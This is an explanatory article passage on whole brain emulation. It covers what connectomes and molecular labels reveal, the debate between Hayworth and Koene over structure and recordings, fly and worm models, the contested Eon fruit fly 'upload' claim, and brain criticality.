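The sign of a synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, is often recoverable too. Eckstein and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify six transmitters from electron-microscope images of fly synapses. It was right for 87 per cent of individual synapses and 94 per cent of neurons. Accuracy was higher for neurons because combining the predictions for a neuron's many synapses can correct occasional mistakes. The transmitter doesn't fully determine the sign, though, because the effect also depends on the receptor. Glutamate, for example, usually excites neurons in mammals but often inhibits them in flies. Labels such as LICONN's identify the type of synapse more directly.

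Ion channels are much harder to identify. They determine how readily a neuron fires and in what pattern, but standard electron-microscope images don't show which ones a cell has. Researchers can often recognise a cell's type from its shape and look up the channels typical of that type, but an individual cell may differ from the average. Expansion methods have labelled more than 20 proteins in one specimen, while mammals have genes for hundreds of channel components. Nobody knows how many labels would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording from neurons in living animals and then labelling the same cells after death, to find the smallest set of markers that predicts how their synapses behave.

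Some neurons also pass current directly to one another through electrical junctions, where the gap between the cells is only about 2 nanometres. Electron microscopists often miss these junctions at the usual resolution of 8 or 10 nanometres per voxel. LICONN has revealed such junctions in astrocytes, which are support cells, using a label for the protein connexin-43. Neurons mostly build theirs from a different connexin, which would need its own label.

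Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and many neuropeptides, can spread beyond the synapse and alter cells that have no direct connection to the cell that released them. Researchers have charted the possible neuropeptide signals in the worm by working out which cells make each peptide and which have a receptor for it. The resulting network is about ten times denser than the worm's synaptic connectome, according to BlueSci's *Mental maps*. Molecular labels could support similar charts in larger brains, which would show which cells can influence which, but not how much of a peptide is present at a given moment.

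Fixation preserves almost none of the brain's activity at the moment of death. The voltage across membranes and the flow of ions through them are lost, and labeling cannot recover them. This may not matter much for long-term memory. When surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, the patients generally wake with their memories intact. The loss matters more for Alipour's hypothesis about consciousness and criticality, because researchers could not measure criticality in preserved tissue. They would have to run a model built from the map to see whether it appeared.

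## Is a wiring diagram enough, or are recordings of activity needed too?

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, thinks a well-preserved brain probably contains the information an emulation would need, even though its activity has stopped. Randal Koene of Carboncopies puts more weight on measuring what a living brain does. Both explained their views at Carboncopies workshops in 2018, the year before Alipour joined a Carboncopies panel.

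### The case for structure

In March 2018 Hayworth's foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's brain by fixing the tissue chemically and then storing it at very low temperature. A month later he argued that such a brain still holds what matters about its owner. As Wiley (2018) recounts in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction*, Hayworth assumes that physical processes in the brain, presumably computations, produce the mind. He argues that people feel they are the same person after a general anaesthetic because they wake up with the same long-term memories, and that nothing else is necessary.

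Hayworth thinks those memories are stored in the pattern and strengths of synaptic connections. The patients whose brains surgeons silence by cooling are good evidence for part of this. If a memory survives while the neurons are silent, something that lasts must store it, and a good enough scan should be able to read whatever that is. Hayworth also doesn't require a perfect copy. He argues that if the mind is a computation, there is no further fact about whether a slightly inaccurate emulation is "really" the same person.

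This argument makes a stronger case about where memories are stored than about how to retrieve them. When a cooled patient warms up, every ion channel and receptor is still in place and the brain starts working again. A modeller with a scan has to infer what those parts were doing, and standard images leave many of them out. Hayworth accepts that this work remains to be done, and he wants neuroscientists to find out what the physical properties of synapses mean computationally.

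### The case for recordings

System identification is a standard way for engineers to model a device whose internal settings they can't see. They feed the device known inputs, measure its outputs, and adjust the model until it produces the same outputs. Koene proposes to do the same with brains. Researchers would estimate the model's parameters, test it against recorded activity, correct it, and repeat.

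Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California have used this approach to build a prosthesis for the hippocampus without using a connectome. According to Wiley (2018) in *Transcending Biology*, electrodes record the firing patterns that enter and leave part of the hippocampus, and a computer learns the transformation between them. Song also recorded firing patterns while rats performed a lever-pressing task. After the rats had forgotten it, he stimulated their neurons with the recorded patterns, also without using a connectome, and they performed the task again.

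Estimating synaptic strengths from recordings requires active neurons, because a silent neuron provides no evidence about its synapses. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* tested stimulation as a remedy in simulated circuits whose true synaptic strengths were known. Stimulating the neurons improved the estimates, but the improvement was significant for only three of the six classes of synapse. In a real brain the true strengths are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the estimates are right. Koene listed this lack of a fully known "ground truth" among his topics for a 2025 workshop, Carboncopies' *Welcome to the Brain Emulation Challenge*.

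The larger problem is the number of parameters. According to Carboncopies' *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 7*, the data needed to fit a model tends to grow exponentially with that number. This is a reason to want a wiring diagram as well as recordings, since the diagram rules out most possible connections before fitting begins. Koene called functional modelling more important than structural modelling, but also said that recordings alone may not be enough.

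### Whose brain?

"Emulation needs recordings" can mean two things. It may mean that researchers must record from the brain they want to emulate, in which case nobody could emulate a person whose brain was stored before anyone recorded its activity. Or it may mean only that researchers must record from *other* brains to learn what a synapse of a certain size or a cell of a certain type does, and then apply that knowledge to the scan.

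Hayworth can accept the second claim. Koene's remarks are compatible with both. He asked what reference library of neuron and synapse types researchers might build, which would come from other brains. Separately, he raised as an open question whether an emulation would also need recordings made before preservation. He also wanted a measurement of the living person, a "neural fingerprint", to check the finished emulation against. Someone could want that even if the scan alone were enough to build the emulation.

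### Two models of the fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) relied on wiring as much as possible in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They simulated about 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain, all identical except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, moves when spikes arrive, leaks back towards rest, and triggers a spike if it reaches −45. The effect of a spike on another neuron is proportional to the number of synapses between the two. The only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse, and the other values come from earlier work. At the strength they chose, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

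Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fire in every simulation. With the connection strengths randomly shuffled, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, 4 did cause extension. The model was therefore right for 95 per cent of the types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. Across all 164 testable predictions, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

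The surprising predictions are better evidence than the totals. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model's failures are also informative. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing, and the model was wrong about some inhibitory cells. It was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding and that probably signals with neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the absolute firing rates to be accurate.

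In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues filled in the missing parameters in another way. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The wiring diagram, together with the assumption that neurons of one type behave alike, reduced the number of parameters they had to estimate from well over a million to 734. They fitted these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without recordings of neural activity, and compared the result with 26 earlier studies of real flies.

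They trained 50 versions. Together, the ten best correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and identified the neurons known to detect motion. Versions with the right wiring but random parameters did well on light and dark but badly on the direction of motion, so training was necessary to predict direction.

Even the trained versions made different predictions. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies, but in the models it preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a very small difference for choosing between opposite predictions. But when Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions that matched T4c's known preference, those versions also correctly predicted the responses of two of the cell types that feed into it.

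In a separate test on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, they could predict activity with a correlation above 0.9 when they knew the strengths of connections, even roughly. That supports Hayworth, provided that a scan can reveal those strengths. The prediction also depends on knowing what task the network performs. Motion detection is a reasonable guess at what part of a fly's visual system does, but nobody could specify a comparable task for a whole human brain, let alone one that would recover a particular person's memories.

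Neither model tests whether wiring can capture a particular individual. The wiring came from some flies and the recordings and behaviour from others, so the models succeeded at predicting what flies have in common.

### What the worm's wiring misses

The most direct comparison of wiring with activity comes from the worm. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time and filmed the calcium signals of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical standard, one neuron influenced the other in 6 per cent of the measured pairs.

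Randi and colleagues also simulated the same experiment from the worm's connectome, including all the indirect routes a signal could take. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The researchers then fitted the signs and strengths of the connections to the data, allowing only connections that exist in the wiring diagram. This improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

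Neuropeptides are part of the explanation. In mutant worms that cannot release them normally, activity matched the wiring somewhat better. The team found 53 pairs in which one neuron influenced the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, and some of these signals arrived in under a second.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to work from a wiring diagram alone, but less so for Hayworth, who counts molecules as part of the preserved structure. Most of the 53 pairs make a matching peptide and receptor, which molecular labels might reveal. The experiment also warrants caution because the worms were immobilised, the engineered strain is sluggish, and peptides can cross a worm's head much faster than they could cross a human brain.

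Randi and colleagues also used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together without stimulation, and the measurements predicted this better than the connectome did. The measurements came from many worms, and the test recordings came from worms without the light-sensitive proteins, so recordings from some animals helped predict activity in others. But this is unusually easy in worms because they are so alike.

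### Recording a few neurons

Using data from one animal to interpret another's wiring is harder in mice, so researchers need another way to infer function from structure. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* provides a start. It describes how a large team recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons in visual cortex while a mouse watched videos, and matched the recordings to the cubic-millimetre map of the same tissue. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used these data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* to show that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and across visual areas.

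A map of connections therefore contains some information about what neurons respond to. But the rule is only a tendency, and researchers cannot use it to tell what a group of neurons responds to without recording from a few of them or finding another clue.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how few neurons would need to be recorded, using pairs of artificial networks that had identical wiring but different settings for their neurons. They trained one network to imitate the other and checked whether its activity matched. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarizes this line of theory as showing that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which one is correct.

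That is encouraging, but even one in every thousand neurons in a human brain would be 83 million. Researchers working on a real brain would also have errors in their wiring diagram and equations, whereas each artificial pair shared the same ones.

The theory doesn't determine whose neurons researchers must record. In Lappalainen's models, measurements from other flies were enough to choose between upward and downward, because T4c cells do the same job in every fly. For a mammal, the answer depends on how much two neurons of the same type can differ in ways that a scan doesn't show. If they differ very little, a library of recordings from other brains should be enough, but nobody has measured these differences well enough to know.

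### The fruit fly "upload"

In March 2026, the chief executive of Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," in a post of the same name (Andregg, 2026). Eon had connected the Shiu model to a simulated body, and a video showed the virtual fly walking, grooming and finding food. Andregg claimed that the wiring, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and a simple neuron model were enough for "91% behavior accuracy".

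That figure matches the share of tested predictions that Shiu and colleagues got right. If it comes from there, it mostly measures how accurately they predicted which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, and it doesn't measure how well the virtual fly walks.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* and Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* rejected the claim. Carboncopies pointed out that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to switch them on. Even random signals could make such a body move like a fly. The glowing brain in the video was a different model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, and did not steer the fly.

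Carboncopies is right about the word "upload". It accepts that testing how much behaviour follows from wiring is worthwhile, and Eon's set-up could be useful for that if it included the shuffled-connection control that Shiu and colleagues used. If a virtual fly with shuffled connections still found the food, the wiring would explain little of that behaviour.

Before calling a fly model a real upload, Carboncopies wants evidence that the model's internal activity matches a living fly's and that the model carries the memories of one individual fly. Researchers could test for memories by teaching a fly something, mapping its brain and checking whether the model shows the same learned behavior. This experiment would do more to resolve the disagreement between Hayworth and Koene than any demonstration that the model can walk.

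### What criticality would imply

Alipour takes no side on this question in the profiles, but the hypothesis about consciousness and criticality bears on it. The reasoning below is an inference from that hypothesis, not a view Alipour has expressed.

The branching ratio, σ, is the average number of further spikes that each spike triggers. If σ is below 1, a single spike sets off a cascade that averages 1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ) spikes in total. A ratio of 0.90 gives 10 spikes, and 0.99 gives 100. So if the ratio rises in proportion to synaptic strength, making every synapse 10 per cent too strong could raise it from 0.90 to 0.99 and make the cascades ten times larger. A further 2 per cent would push the ratio above 1, where some cascades never die out.

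Random errors in a scan would largely cancel out in this average, but a consistent error, such as a slightly wrong rule for converting a synapse's size into its strength, would not. If Alipour's hypothesis is correct, a model could have perfect wiring and still be on the wrong side of the transition, and researchers would need measurements of living brains to notice.

Researchers dispute whether brains operate near criticality. The main evidence is that cascades in cortex follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes a cascade rarer by the same factor. *Critical brain networks* gives an exponent of about 3/2 for cultured tissue, which makes that factor about 32. *Emergent complex neural dynamics* (2010) notes that several other mechanisms can produce similar statistics, but concludes that later experiments exclude most of them. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) still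 argue in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* for a different origin. The link to consciousness is even less certain, since *Self-organized criticality in neural network models* (2012) reports that researchers have found these cascades in anaesthetised rats as well as awake monkeys.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a modeller might not need recordings from the individual. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, narrowed down the parameters of a wiring-based model by requiring its activity to be realistic in general ways. The modeller could likewise require a branching ratio close to 1. The model might even reach that ratio by itself. In the Brain Inspired episode *BI 216 Woodrow Shew and Keith Hengen*, the guests argue that the brain regulates itself towards criticality, and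 a model with the same regulation should drift there too.

Alipour asks in the PAN Lab profile whether one fundamental principle governs experience, representation and the link between sensing and movement. If criticality were that principle, researchers could learn it from any suitable brain. But two people can have the same branching ratio and different memories, so tuning a model to criticality would not help it model a particular person.
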